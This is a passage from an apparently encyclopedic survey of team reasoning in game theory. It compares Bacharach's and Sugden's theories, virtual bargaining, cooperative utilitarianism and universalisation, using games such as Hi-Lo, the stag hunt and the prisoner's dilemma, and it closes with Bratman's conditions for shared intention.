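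The same formula applies to the stag hunt if players who think "I" go ahead. With the payoffs used earlier, the pair's average payoff is 4 for joint restraint, 1.5 for a split and 2 when both go ahead, so Ann should restrain herself as a team reasoner when ω is above 1/3. As an individual, she would need to be more than 2/3 sure that Ben would restrain himself. If ω is 0.4, restraint gives her 1.6 on average and going ahead gives her 2.4, but as a team reasoner she should still restrain herself for the sake of the pair. Team reasoning makes joint restraint easier to reach partly because Ann accepts a risk that she would refuse as an individual.

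The result is more extreme when u_F is at least as high as u_D, since the cooperative protocol is then best at every value of ω above zero. If joint defection gives each player 3 instead of 6, a split still averages 5, which is now better for the group than joint defection, and the cooperative protocol is worth ω² + 4ω + 3. Even with only a 1 percent chance that Ben thinks "we", this is 3.04, slightly more than the 3 from joint defection. So Ann should cooperate although she is almost certain that Ben will free-ride. Her own expected payoff from cooperating is 0.08, compared with 3.07 from defecting.

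Bacharach accepted that people who reason as a team may be exploited by others who don't, and he wanted to explain experiments in which this happens to some cooperators. Robert Sugden did not accept it, and in his version of the theory nobody has to act without assurance about the others. They disagreed partly about the theory's purpose. Bacharach's version is plausible as a description of people who sacrifice themselves for a group, but it is demanding as advice to parties who distrust each other, because the first to reason as a member of the group risks being exploited.

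Bacharach also used the theory to explain why both choices are common when people play the prisoner's dilemma once for money. Those who see the game as "ours" cooperate and the rest defect. Each group finds its own answer obvious, and he could say that both are right, like two people who see a duck and a rabbit in the same drawing. But if all team reasoners cooperate and no one else does, then ω is the share of players who cooperate, which is typically 40 to 50 percent. That is at or below the threshold of 1/2 in the example, so team reasoners who knew ω would have no reason to prefer cooperation. The explanation works for games with a lower threshold, or if team reasoners overestimate how many others think as they do.

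### Acting as a team with nobody in charge

The theory appeals to people without a central authority because each of them can work out the same plan separately. Noichl and Marx (2023), in *Simulation of Group Agency*, follow Bacharach in modelling this with a fictional coordinator. In a game between Ann and Ben, they add the team as a third player, which picks a whole profile (an action for each person) instead of a single action. If Ann and Ben have two actions each, the team has four profiles to pick from. Each team reasoner then acts as though she had received instructions from the coordinator.

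An imaginary coordinator cannot punish anyone, but this does not matter in Hi-Lo. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who thinks "we" needs no threat of punishment, because she counts her private gain from defecting only insofar as it affects the group's utility, U. However, her reasoning this way does not stop a player who thinks "I" from defecting.

Noichl and Marx simulated 100 agents on a grid, some of them team reasoners and others the rational individuals of standard game theory. Cooperative team reasoning could sustain itself under favourable conditions, such as when enough of the games were coordination games. Its success also depended on how many rational individuals there were and how capable they were. Noichl and Marx cite two earlier models that used only the prisoner's dilemma. Team reasoners die out in Amadae and Lempert's model but survive in Newton's, which has a slightly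 different set-up.

The main limit of Bacharach's theory for people who need to make a joint choice is that none of them can decide to adopt the "we" frame. Ann, thinking as an individual, may see that she and Ben would both gain if they both thought as a team. In Bacharach's account, seeing this may prompt her to adopt the frame, but she cannot choose it as a means to her ends. The team cannot decide to form itself either. If identifying with the group were an action of the group, a group would already have to exist to take it, and Gold and Sugden note that this would lead to an infinite regress.

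One person can try to change how another sees the situation. In notes for a chapter he did not live to write, Bacharach gave the example of asking "Would you like to dance?" The question brings to mind something that only the two of them can do together, and so prompts the thought of them as a pair. He also mentioned people who see that they could write a paper together or bring down an appalling government. In Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, an invitation like this can be the first step towards an agreement that binds both people. For Bacharach, it works by influencing the other person's frame, and it may fail. In a prisoner's dilemma it could even backfire, if the person proposing cooperation talks so much about cheating that the other starts to think about being double-crossed.

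## Team reasoning that waits for assurance

Robert Sugden developed his theory of team reasoning separately from Bacharach, and the two theories differ on what someone should do when she doubts the other party. In Bacharach's theory, a team reasoner may have to cooperate with a person she is almost sure will take advantage of her. Sugden's theory never requires this, because endorsing team reasoning doesn't affect what she does until she has reason to believe that the others endorse it too.

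Sugden also gives people more choice over how they reason. For Bacharach, coming to think as a "we" is something that happens to a person. In Sugden's theory, as Gold explains, a person chooses both whether to identify with the group and whether to reason as a member of it.

### The mutually assured schema

Gold and Sugden write out Sugden's version in the same form as Bacharach's. S is again the group, U measures how well an outcome serves its aim, and A is a profile. Ann reasons as follows:

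1. I belong to S.
2. I identify with S and acknowledge U as its objective.
3. The members of S have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them identifies with S and acknowledges U as its objective.
4. They have reciprocal reason to believe that each of them endorses mutually assured team reasoning and acts on it.
5. They have common reason to believe that A gives a higher U than any other profile.

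So I should do my part of A.

A person has reason to believe something if she could infer it from claims she accepts, using rules of inference she accepts. The idea comes from David Lewis's work on convention. Suppose Ann accepts that Ben has always kept his word and that the past is a guide to the future. Then she has reason to believe that he will keep it tomorrow, even if he is about to break it. Common reason to believe has the same layers as common knowledge, with "has reason to believe" in place of "knows".

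Reciprocal reason to believe has these layers too, but it leaves out what each person believes about herself. Ann has reason to believe that Ben will cooperate, and reason to believe that Ben has reason to believe that she will. It does not follow that she has reason to believe that she herself will cooperate, which would be an odd premise for someone still deciding. In Gold and Sugden's example, two people have played the prisoner's dilemma many times and always cooperated. Each can expect the other to cooperate again, and can work out that the other expects the same of her, but she still has to decide whether to cooperate.

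In the second premise, "acknowledge" is weaker than "want". Ann is ready to do her part in joint action for the group's objective, but she need not want to pursue that objective if the others do nothing for it.

Sugden claims only that a person might endorse the schema, not that it is valid, which is why he needs the fourth premise. If team reasoning were valid and everyone could see this, Ann could infer from Ben's rationality and his identification with the pair that he would do his part. Sugden does not think there is a single standard of rationality that would support this inference, so Ann needs some other reason to expect Ben to reason as she does.

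### A treaty that waits for ratification

The fourth premise looks circular because it refers to the schema it belongs to. Ann should act on the schema only if Ben endorses it, and in endorsing it, he accepts a rule to act only if Ann endorses it.

Gold and Sugden reply by comparing such commitments to international treaties that take effect only when a certain number of states have ratified them. A state that ratifies early is committed from that moment, but it does not have to act until enough others have ratified. The treaty's terms refer to its own ratification, and nobody finds this puzzling. An AI company that promised to slow down if its rivals made the same promise would be making this kind of commitment. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) uses the comparison of a contract that takes effect once both parties have signed.

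The treaty comparison answers the circularity objection, but it makes assurance look easier to get than it is. States ratify treaties in public and someone counts the ratifications, whereas nobody can see Ann endorse a way of reasoning.

Gold and Sugden say that Ben could get the assurance he needs from a public act of commitment, of the kind Margaret Gilbert describes, or from repeated experience of a practice. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers who ask, a resident may take this as evidence that the others see themselves as a group with a shared aim and act on it. She would still have to decide whether to endorse that way of reasoning herself. Sugden argues in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003) that people can have this assurance even if none of them is obliged to act on team reasoning.

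### Advice to someone who doubts the other party

Sugden illustrates his disagreement with Bacharach using a dilemma in which Ann and Ben each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the other gets 2. If the group's payoff is the sum of the two, the pair does better with one cooperator than with none, so a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind should cooperate however unlikely she thinks it is that the other player will. In Sugden's schema, the fourth premise is false if Ann has no reason to believe that Ben is a team reasoner, so no conclusion follows and she is free to defect.

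Sugden objects that Bacharach leaves no place for reciprocity. People who cooperate usually see themselves as doing their part on the understanding that others will do theirs, and Ann has no such understanding with Ben if he is about to defect.

Sugden requires "adequate" assurance but does not define it as a probability. The threshold matters in the stag hunt because, with the payoffs used earlier, individual reasoning would lead Ann to restrain herself once she was more than 2/3 sure that Ben would. If adequate assurance means being 90 percent sure, mutually assured team reasoning never leads her to restrain herself when individual reasoning would not. It would then change what she does only in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where an individual who is certain of the other's cooperation would still defect.

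Sugden would not see this as a failure, because he thinks the same action can express different intentions. In his example, a baker hands over a loaf and the customer pays for it. An observer would see the same thing whether the customer pays only because running off would do her more harm than the bread is worth, or pays as her part of an exchange that benefits them both.

### Where the first assurance comes from

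Suppose Ann and Ben both endorse the schema but have never met and cannot talk. Neither has any reason to believe that the other endorses it, so in a prisoner's dilemma both may defect. If they do, each has followed the schema correctly, but they are no better off than if neither had known of it.

Part of the answer is that endorsing the schema carries no risk. The first state to ratify a treaty does not have to trust the others, because it owes nothing until they ratify too. Likewise, Ann can declare that she will cooperate with anyone who declares the same, and she loses nothing if Ben stays silent. But she may not mean it, and Ben can doubt her for the same reason Aumann gave for discounting promises in the stag hunt.

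The better reply is that people can get their first assurance from cooperation that did not depend on it. They may begin to cooperate because they will meet again and fear retaliation, or because a convention happens to suit them all. Once the practice exists, they can come to see it as something they do together, and those who see it that way can start to rely on each other in cases where fear of retaliation or convention would not be enough.

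Some practices provide better evidence of team reasoning than others. Customers who pay for their bread provide little, since self-interest explains their behaviour just as well. Strangers who give directions provide more, because they gain nothing by it and could walk on. Parties who have only ever cooperated when it benefited them have little of this better evidence, and they would need it most in a one-off choice with high stakes.

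Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, doubts that evidence can assure a team reasoner that the others are team reasoners too. He argues that if team reasoning differs in kind from individual reasoning about means and ends, the belief that others are team reasoners must be rational without resting on evidence in the usual way. If he is right, a record of past cooperation could not provide the assurance Sugden requires, and we would need another explanation of what makes the belief rational.

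*The Paradox of Social Interaction* suggests that people start by assuming that what they know is shared, and that noticing otherwise takes effort. This assumption could be one source of initial assurance, since it requires no evidence about the particular people involved. But it can be wrong, and can give people assurance about a plan that none of them wants. In one of the paper's examples, every student at a party disapproves of heavy drinking, believes that the others all approve of it, and goes along with it.

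### What the group is trying to achieve

The fifth premise requires one profile that is best for the group. In Hi-Lo everyone can agree on which one that is, but when the members' interests differ, they need some way to weigh one person's gain against another's.

Many writers on team reasoning rank outcomes by the sum or average of the members' payoffs, which give the same ranking. This allows a group to accept a loss for one member if the others gain more, which Gold connects with John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism neglects the separateness of persons. The sum is also meaningful only if Ann's and Ben's points measure the same thing.

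Sugden distinguishes a team's collective interest from its members' common interests, and he thinks people who cooperate for mutual benefit pursue their common interests. He measures each player's benefit relative to her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, a strategy profile is a mutually beneficial practice if it gives both players more than their maximin payoffs.

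He rejects measuring benefit against what the players would get by reasoning as individuals, because the baker and his customer would trade even if both were self-interested. By that measure, their trade would bring no benefit, though they can plainly see it as benefiting them both.

With three or more players, Sugden also requires that every smaller group of players benefit from what the remaining players do. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol are stuck in a snowdrift, each in a separate car with a shovel. Clearing a way out lowers the diggers' payoffs by 6 in total, split equally, and raises every driver's payoff by 4. Each driver can guarantee a payoff of 0 by waiting. If all three dig, each gets 2. If only Ann and Ben dig, they get 1 each and Carol gets 4, so all three still do better than 0. But Sugden's condition rules out this plan, because Ann and Ben would get at least 1 by digging whatever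 Carol did, and so gain nothing from her part in it.

Only one outcome passes his test in two of the earlier games. In the stag hunt, each player can guarantee 2 by going ahead, and only joint restraint gives both more. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, each can guarantee 6, and only joint cooperation gives both more. But in Hi-Lo the guarantee is 0, so both (low, low) and (high, high) pass.

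Sugden accepts this because he wants to allow for practices that are useful but not ideal. Drivers follow many informal rules about who gives way. They could not have worked these rules out by asking what would be best for traffic, and a better set may well exist. They can still see themselves as taking part in something that benefits them all. In his 2014 version of the schema, the players therefore need reciprocal reason to believe both that each endorses the schema and that each will do her part of a particular mutually beneficial practice. As a result, the schema does not help two newcomers to Hi-Lo who have no practice to follow, although Hi-Lo was the game that originally made team reasoning attractive.

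Gold reports that Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas (2015) formalized these ideas and combined them with Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Pareto efficiency is enough to rule out (low, low).

### Choosing what you would have agreed

Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, propose that people ask what they would agree to if they could negotiate. If the answer is obvious to everyone, they can each do their part without negotiating.

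In this theory, the players first set aside any agreement that one of them could exploit, meaning that she could gain by breaking it while making the other worse off. For each remaining agreement, they then multiply together the players' gains over having no agreement. The agreement with the largest product is the best. This second step comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and Misyak and Chater treat it as provisional.

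The three approaches differ in the following game. Ann and Ben could open a shop together, but each must choose one kind of shop to prepare for without talking to the other. Either can instead take a job worth 2. Whoever prepares for a shop that the other has not prepared for gets nothing.

| | Ann gets | Ben gets | Sum | Do both get more than 2? | Product of gains over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
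| **Bakery** | 12 | 1 | 13 | no | −10 |
| **Café** | 8 | 3 | 11 | yes | 6 |
| **Bookshop** | 5 | 5 | 10 | yes | 9 |

A team that maximises the sum opens the bakery, although Ben would gain 1 by taking the job instead. Virtual bargainers open the bookshop. They would never agree on the bakery, because Ben could break the agreement by taking the job, and Ann would then lose 12.

Sugden's test rules out the bakery but does not settle the choice between the café and the bookshop. Pareto efficiency does not help, because Ann prefers the café and Ben prefers the bookshop. If they already had a practice of opening cafés, Sugden's team reasoners would open another. Without one, they would have to compare the sizes of their gains, and the answer would depend on how they measured them. Suppose they express each gain as a share of the most that person could gain from any shop. The café gives Ann 60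 percent and Ben 33 percent, while the bookshop gives Ann 30 percent and Ben 100 percent. If they want the smaller share to be as large as possible, they should open the café. If they apply the same rule to the gains in points, they should open the bookshop, because the smaller gain is 3 from the bookshop and 1 from the café.

The sum also depends on units. If someone doubled all of Ben's numbers, for example by recording his payoffs in a different currency, the sums would be 14, 14 and 15, and the team would open the bookshop. Doubling his numbers would not change Sugden's test or the virtual bargain.

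Virtual bargaining is sensitive to power instead. Suppose Ann's job is worth 4 rather than 2. She now gains only 1 from the bookshop, so its product falls to 3, while the café's is 4. Because she has a better alternative, Ann gets the café, which she prefers. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* has a cruder example, in which a gangster and his frightened side-kick both know who would end up with a stolen watch, so they needn't discuss it. Sensitivity to power is a strength in a theory of how people behave, but it is harder to accept in an account of what is best for the gangster and the side-kick as a group.

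In the prisoner's dilemma, virtual bargaining leads to joint defection, because either player could exploit an agreement to cooperate. Misyak and Chater therefore tested the theory on a dilemma with a third option, a "boobytrap". A player who sets the trap gets the same payoffs as a cooperator, minus 1 point, but anyone who defects against her gets −100. Standard game theory implies that nobody should set the trap, since cooperating is always 1 point better, and that both players should therefore defect. Virtual bargainers would agree to set it just often enough to make defection worse on average than cooperation, which in this game is slightly more than one time in 14.

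Eighteen students played both games with changing partners. They defected 92.5 percent of the time in the ordinary dilemma and 8.9 percent of the time in the game with the trap, which they set in 21.7 percent of their choices. Traps were common enough that a selfish player did better by cooperating, so standard theory can explain the fall in defection. It can't explain why people paid to set the traps. They may have been keeping to a virtual bargain, but they may also have liked the thought of a cheat being punished. Misyak and Chater suggest testing this by letting a coin decide the other player's move. Someone who wants to see defectors suffer would still set the trap, but someone keeping to a virtual bargain would have no reason to, because a coin can't make a bargain.

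*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises a more basic objection, drawn from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". The paper grants that a real agreement can give people a reason to act. But Ann and Ben have only an agreement they would have made, which gives neither of them rational grounds to expect the other to keep to it. In Hi-Lo this may matter little, since they only need a way to pick out (high, high). In the stag hunt they would obviously agree on joint restraint, and neither could exploit the agreement, but Ann would still need the assurance about Ben that Sugden asks for.

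## Whether it can be rational to start reasoning as a team

Neither Bacharach nor Sugden claims that Ann ought to think of herself and Ben as "we". In Bacharach's theory she either comes to think this way or doesn't, and in Sugden's she is free to endorse team reasoning or not. Other philosophers have held that reason or morality requires people to act as members of a group. If they are right, someone who refuses to join in is making a mistake, and the others could in principle prove it to her.

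### The utilitarian case

Gold and Sugden report that David Hodgson used the Hi-Lo game in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) to argue that rule utilitarianism does not reduce to act utilitarianism. An act utilitarian does whatever will have the best consequences, given what other people do, while a rule utilitarian follows the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them.

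Two act utilitarians who play Hi-Lo face the same regress as two selfish players, because each should choose whatever the other will. Rule utilitarians, by contrast, would both follow the rule "choose high". Hodgson saw a similar difficulty with promises. Whether it is best for Ann to keep a promise may depend on whether Ben expects her to, but Ben has reason to expect it only if he already thinks keeping it would be best.

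In *Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan tried to resolve an apparent contradiction in utilitarian theory. In his best-known example, two agents, Whiff and Poof, each choose whether to push a button. Each cell of the table has one number because both agents care only about the total good.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

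If neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, since pushing alone would have reduced the result from 6 to 0. Both have acted rightly by the act utilitarian's standard, yet they have produced 6 when they could have produced 10. Following a rule can also fail, since the result is 0 if Whiff follows the rule "push" while Poof does nothing.

Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however few, would together produce the best results they could, given what everyone else did. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* quotes his two-step solution from his book. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. So Whiff and Poof should both push if both are willing, but Whiff shouldn't push if Poof is unwilling and won't push.

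Woodard's *Group-Based Reasons for Action* uses a Hi-Lo game with the same numbers, 10 and 6, to argue that reasons based on what a group could do help to explain why one answer seems obviously correct. Woodard starts with a game without conflict so that nobody is distracted by doubts about what is best for the group. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, argues more generally that what Ann can achieve depends on other people, many of whom are also trying to work out what they ought to do. Moral guidance therefore can't only be about how to react to what they do, because moral reasons partly determine what they do.

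These arguments show that people with a common moral aim need some way of acting on it together. They are weaker when applied to someone without that aim. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who wants only the payoff of 10 for herself can agree with everything Regan wrote about utilitarians and still defect.

### Doing without the unwilling

Bacharach called the logic of Regan's second step restricted team reasoning. It applies when the willing members of a group know who the unwilling ones are. The willing members still want what is best for the whole group, but they choose a plan only for themselves and treat the others' actions as given.

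Suppose Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan live in a village that floods. A wall needs all four to build it and would be worth 10 to each. A lower bank needs only three and would be worth 8 to each of the four, whether or not they helped. Working on either lowers a worker's payoff by 3, and an unfinished wall or bank is worth nothing. The best plan for all four is to build the wall, which leaves each with 7, a total of 28. But Dan has said he will stay at home, and the others know he means it.

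| Plan for Ann, Ben and Carol | Each of them gets | Dan gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work on the wall** | −3 | 0 | −9 |
| **Work on the bank** | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| **Stay at home** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If they stick to the plan that would have been best for four, they waste their work, whereas as restricted team reasoners they build the bank.

Ann, Ben and Carol count Dan's benefit in the total although he does nothing. If the bank were worth only 2.5 to each villager, the three of them would each lose 0.5 by building it and Dan would gain 2.5. The total would be 1, which is more than zero, so they should still build it. Sugden would object, as he does to Bacharach's account of lone cooperators, that this leaves no place for reciprocity.

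### Choosing the unit that serves one's goals

Everyday cooperation suggests that people commonly think as a group. In *Why thinking as a team is more important than ever*, Papineau (2020) gives queueing, voting and supporting community projects as examples. These can seem pointless to a self-centred reasoner, since others' cooperation may make her own contribution unnecessary. Papineau thinks collective reasoning is rational, but the fact that people reason this way does not show that anyone who doesn't is irrational.

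Susan Hurley offered an argument that might persuade such a person. In *Natural Reasons* (1989), she advised people to survey the possible units of agency in their circumstances, ask which one there should be, and then help bring it about. *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003) defends her underlying assumption that judging actions by their consequences does not require the agent to be an individual.

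Hurley (2005), in *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading*, explains that the consequences of a unit's actions depend on what happens outside the unit. If the unit is Ann, Ben's choice is part of the background, along with the weather, whereas if the unit is the pair, both choices are still open and only the weather is background. Even as an individual, Ann can see that the pair could bring about outcomes she prefers to any she could bring about alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, two individual reasoners get 6 each, and a pair acting as one unit gets 8 each.

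However, Ann can change only her own reasoning, not Ben's. If Ben will cooperate whatever she does, starting to think as "we" lowers her payoff from 10 to 8. If he will defect whatever she does, it lowers it from 6 to 0. Suppose instead that Ben cooperates only if he recognises Ann as a team reasoner, which he does with probability r if she is one and never if she isn't. Her expected payoff is then 8r if she becomes a team reasoner and 6 if she doesn't, so she gains by changing if r is above 3/4. But her reason for changing would be its effect on Ben, and she would do even better if she could make him think she was a team reasoner and then defect.

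David Gauthier tried to build cooperation into the idea of rationality. As Gold reports, he claimed in 2013 that a rational theory of interaction gives all the parties a single set of directives, and that each party's directive assumes the others accept theirs. The outcome must be efficient and must distribute the expected gains from cooperation fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except joint defection is efficient, because only from joint defection can someone be made better off without making the other worse off. But when one player exploits the other, the payoffs are 10 and 0. Compared with joint defection, one gains 4 and the other loses 6, which is not a fair distribution. Joint cooperation gains each of them 2.

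*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* sets out an argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that shows how far this departs from standard theory. If rationality singles out one profile and everyone knows this, each player can predict what the others will do. If that profile is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player could do better by departing from it, so it isn't rational for her to stay. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so it can't be the uniquely rational profile if being rational means giving the best reply. Gauthier has to reject that definition and give people a reason to accept his own. He argued that a society formed for mutual benefit could adopt his principle, but conceded that he had not yet connected this social morality with rational choice.

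Game theorists have had trouble showing that rationality requires players to choose the best profile, even in games like Hi-Lo, where that profile is an equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them if there is one, but they regarded it as a temporary workaround. Aumann's argument that a promise to restrain oneself in the stag hunt carries no information later persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the principle.

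### Whose goals?

Bacharach, Sugden and Gold all deny that a person can choose to reason as a team on the grounds that it best serves her goals. Goals always belong to some agent, so Ann can only compare individual and team reasoning by how well they serve either her own goal as an individual or the pair's goal. Whichever goal she uses, she is already reasoning as an individual or as a member of the pair when she makes the comparison.

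If Ann feels pulled both ways, Gold and Sugden compare her to someone who is drawn to two options and can't form a settled preference between them. Just as that person can't work out what she wants by reasoning about means and ends, Ann can't use such reasoning to work out whether she is acting as an individual or as a member of the team.

Gold considers two readings of Hurley's advice and thinks both fail. On the first, Ann should pick the unit that best serves her individual goals. But if groups can be agents too, Hurley needs to explain why the individual's goals should determine the choice of unit. On the second, Ann should pick the unit that best serves moral goals, which belong to nobody in particular. But people usually think as individuals, so in practice Ann would be relying on her own ethical views, and Hurley would again be giving priority to the individual.

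Gold's criticism of the second reading seems weaker. Ann may have to work out by herself what morality requires, but that does not make the requirement hers alone, any more than doing a sum by herself makes the answer hers alone. The second reading needs a moral goal that binds people whether or not they accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether any such goals exist, and game theory can't settle the question.

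Elizabeth Anderson proposed that people's reasons depend on their social identities. Someone who identifies as an isolated individual has reason to maximise her own utility, while someone who identifies as a member of a group has reason to use team reasoning. *The Rationality of Team Reasoning* (2024) objects that this doesn't solve the problem, because a person whose identities conflict still has to choose between them. Anderson thought that morality requires people to reconcile their identities by identifying with a community that includes everyone, Kant's Kingdom of Ends, but she admitted that she had no argument that reason requires it. *The Rationality of Team Reasoning* turns instead to Christine Korsgaard's idea of practical identity, roughly a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. This could explain why a committed member of a group would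 be betraying herself by defecting, but it is less clear how it could motivate someone who has never valued herself as a member.

### Browne's challenge

Katharine Browne's *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) asks whether the theory of team reasoning can guide people's choices as well as describe them. Supporters of the theory prefer it to standard game theory mainly because it can recommend choosing high in Hi-Lo and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Browne points out that these recommendations are for people who are already team members, which leaves open what reason an individual has to become one.

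Hurley tries to close this gap by showing that an individual gains from joining. The gain gives Ann a reason to join only if she can't get it otherwise, and Browne argues that Hurley fails to show that Ann can't.

To see the objection in Hi-Lo, with its payoffs of 2 and 1, suppose Ann knows that Ben is a team reasoner and will choose high. She gets 2 by choosing high, whether she does so as a member of the team or as an individual giving the best reply to Ben. If she expects him to choose low, she can expect to get nothing by following the team's plan and 1 by choosing low as an individual. Roth had likewise argued that people don't need team reasoning if they have conclusive evidence that the others are team reasoners.

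Team reasoners have a good answer in Hi-Lo. Ann can rely on Ben to choose high only because he reasons as a team member or expects her to. If neither of them reasons this way or expects the other to, they face the regress again. An individual reasoner doesn't have to use team reasoning herself, but she still depends on someone being disposed to use it, or on a convention or salient label that leads both players to choose high.

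Team reasoning is certainly not redundant in the prisoner's dilemma, because Ann, reasoning as an individual, would defect even if she were sure that Ben would cooperate. But she loses by joining the team, whatever Ben does. Browne's challenge therefore leaves Hurley in an awkward position, because Ann can often do without joining when it would serve her own goals, and joining goes against those goals when it would change what she does.

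*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, published online five months after Browne's article, in effect accepts the gap. It argues only that playing the best outcome can be rational for someone if she already identifies with the group. It calls the problems with proving that she should identify with the group "probably insuperable" and suggests resting the case on morality.

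### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Players can also reach cooperation while still reasoning as individuals, if each asks a different question. In the economist John Roemer's theory of Kantian equilibrium, each player picks the action that would be best for her if everybody took it. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality leads to the same choice by a different argument. If a choice is rational for Ann, it is also rational for anyone in the same position, so she need only compare outcomes in which both players act alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, she gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, so she cooperates.

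Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, reports the main objection that this is magical thinking, because Ann reasons as though her choice could make Ben choose the same. Istrate replies that he is describing how people reason, and cites experiments in which people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. That is a fair defence of a descriptive theory, but it doesn't show that Ann ought to reason this way.

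Hofstadter's version relies on Ann's belief that Ben thinks as she does, not on magic. Let m be the probability that their choices will match. If she bases her choice on this probability, cooperating is worth 8m and defecting is worth 6m + 10(1 − m), so she should cooperate if m is above 5/6. Binmore would reject the calculation because Ann's choice doesn't cause Ben's, so the likely match gives her no reason to give up the extra 2 she would get by defecting if Ben cooperates. Even if Ann accepts the calculation, she needs strong evidence that Ben is like her, and she has none if he has announced that he will defect.

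In Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, universalising leads to the same choice as team reasoning does when the team wants the highest average payoff. The two methods lead to different choices when people do best by doing different things. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a canoe and each can paddle or steer. The payoffs are from one of Istrate's examples, except that Ann gets 210 instead of 200 if she steers while Ben paddles, which breaks a tie.

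| | Ben: paddle | Ben: steer |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: paddle** | 10, 10 | 100, 200 |
| **Ann: steer** | 210, 100 | 6, 6 |

If Ann and Ben both ask what would happen if everyone did the same, they compare 10 with 6, and both paddle. If they reason as a team and want the highest total, Ann steers and Ben paddles, and both are far better off. Randomising helps the universalisers only partly. In Istrate's original game, they do best when each steers with a probability of about 0.49, which gives each about 79 on average, compared with an average of 150 when they take different roles.

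The universalisers can do as well as the team if they universalise a procedure rather than an action. Ann and Ben might each toss a coin and tell the other the result, with Ann steering if the coins match and Ben steering if they don't. For a class of games with suitable symmetries, Istrate proves that team reasoning could justify all the outcomes people can reach by such common procedures, and others too. For example, a team might aim for an outcome in the prisoner's dilemma in which Ann cooperates and Ben defects, which Istrate doubts anyone should call Kantian.

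### Arguing with a hold-out

Suppose Dan, in the flooded village, understands all these arguments and still stays at home. His neighbours can't show that he has reasoned badly. He gets 8 from a bank that others build and would get 7 from helping with the wall, so if he expects them to build the bank without him, staying at home serves his own goals. He can't show that his neighbours have reasoned badly either. If there is no neutral standpoint from which to choose between "I" and "we", thinking as an individual is no more rational a starting point than thinking as a team.

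They can still call him unfair, and that may move him if he cares about fairness. They can also try to get him to see the flood as a problem for all four of them, though by Bacharach's account they would be changing how he sees it rather than proving anything to him.

The restricted team reasoners' willingness to build the bank without Dan weakens their position. If Dan believed that they would build nothing without him, he would help, because he would get 7 from the wall and 0 from staying at home. But if they know that he is staying at home, they will build the bank, because a total of 23 is better than 0, and Dan can work this out. To get the wall, they would have to commit in advance to not building the bank, or penalize Dan by more than 1 for staying at home.

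## Shared intention: linked plans, we-intentions and joint commitments

Dan's neighbours would have got their wall if all four villagers had decided to build it together and kept to that decision. They would then have had a shared intention. Philosophers of action have studied shared intentions mostly separately from the economists, using smaller examples such as two people going for a walk.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, identifies shared intention by how people talk. In one example, someone asks a man what he is doing this afternoon, and he points to a friend and answers, "We're going shopping." If the questioner took this to mean that he and his friend each intend to go shopping, the man could fairly object that he had said something else.

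People can behave the same way whether they are acting together or separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers performing a piece in the same park might make exactly the same movements, but only the dancers run to the shelter together. Searle concludes that the two groups must differ in what they intend.

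Most philosophers look for shared intention in the mind of each participant, because people who act together are usually committed to what they are doing. Attributing the intention to the group of dancers itself would not capture this commitment, since a group can have a purpose that its members do not care about. The encyclopedia gives the example of a physics student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. He does his research, thinks about his mortgage and has no interest in the race.

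### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of the ordinary plans of individuals. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, illustrates Bratman's idea of a plan with an academic who applies for a fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year. She can aim at both while knowing that she can't have both, but she can't rationally plan to take both. Someone who intends to do something must also find the means, set aside options that would prevent it, and not reopen the question without good cause.

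In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two people walking down Fifth Avenue together while a stranger walks beside them at the same pace. None of the three bumps into the others, each does what is best for him given what the others are doing, and all of this may be common knowledge. The three are therefore in something like a Nash equilibrium, but only two of them are walking together. Bratman proposes that two people share an intention to walk if these conditions hold:

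1. Each intends that the two of them walk.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because the other intends it too.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together.
4. Each is at least slightly disposed to help the other if help is needed.
5. Each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's does.
6. Each adjusts to the other's intentions and actions in ways that keep the walk going.
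7. All of this is common knowledge between them.

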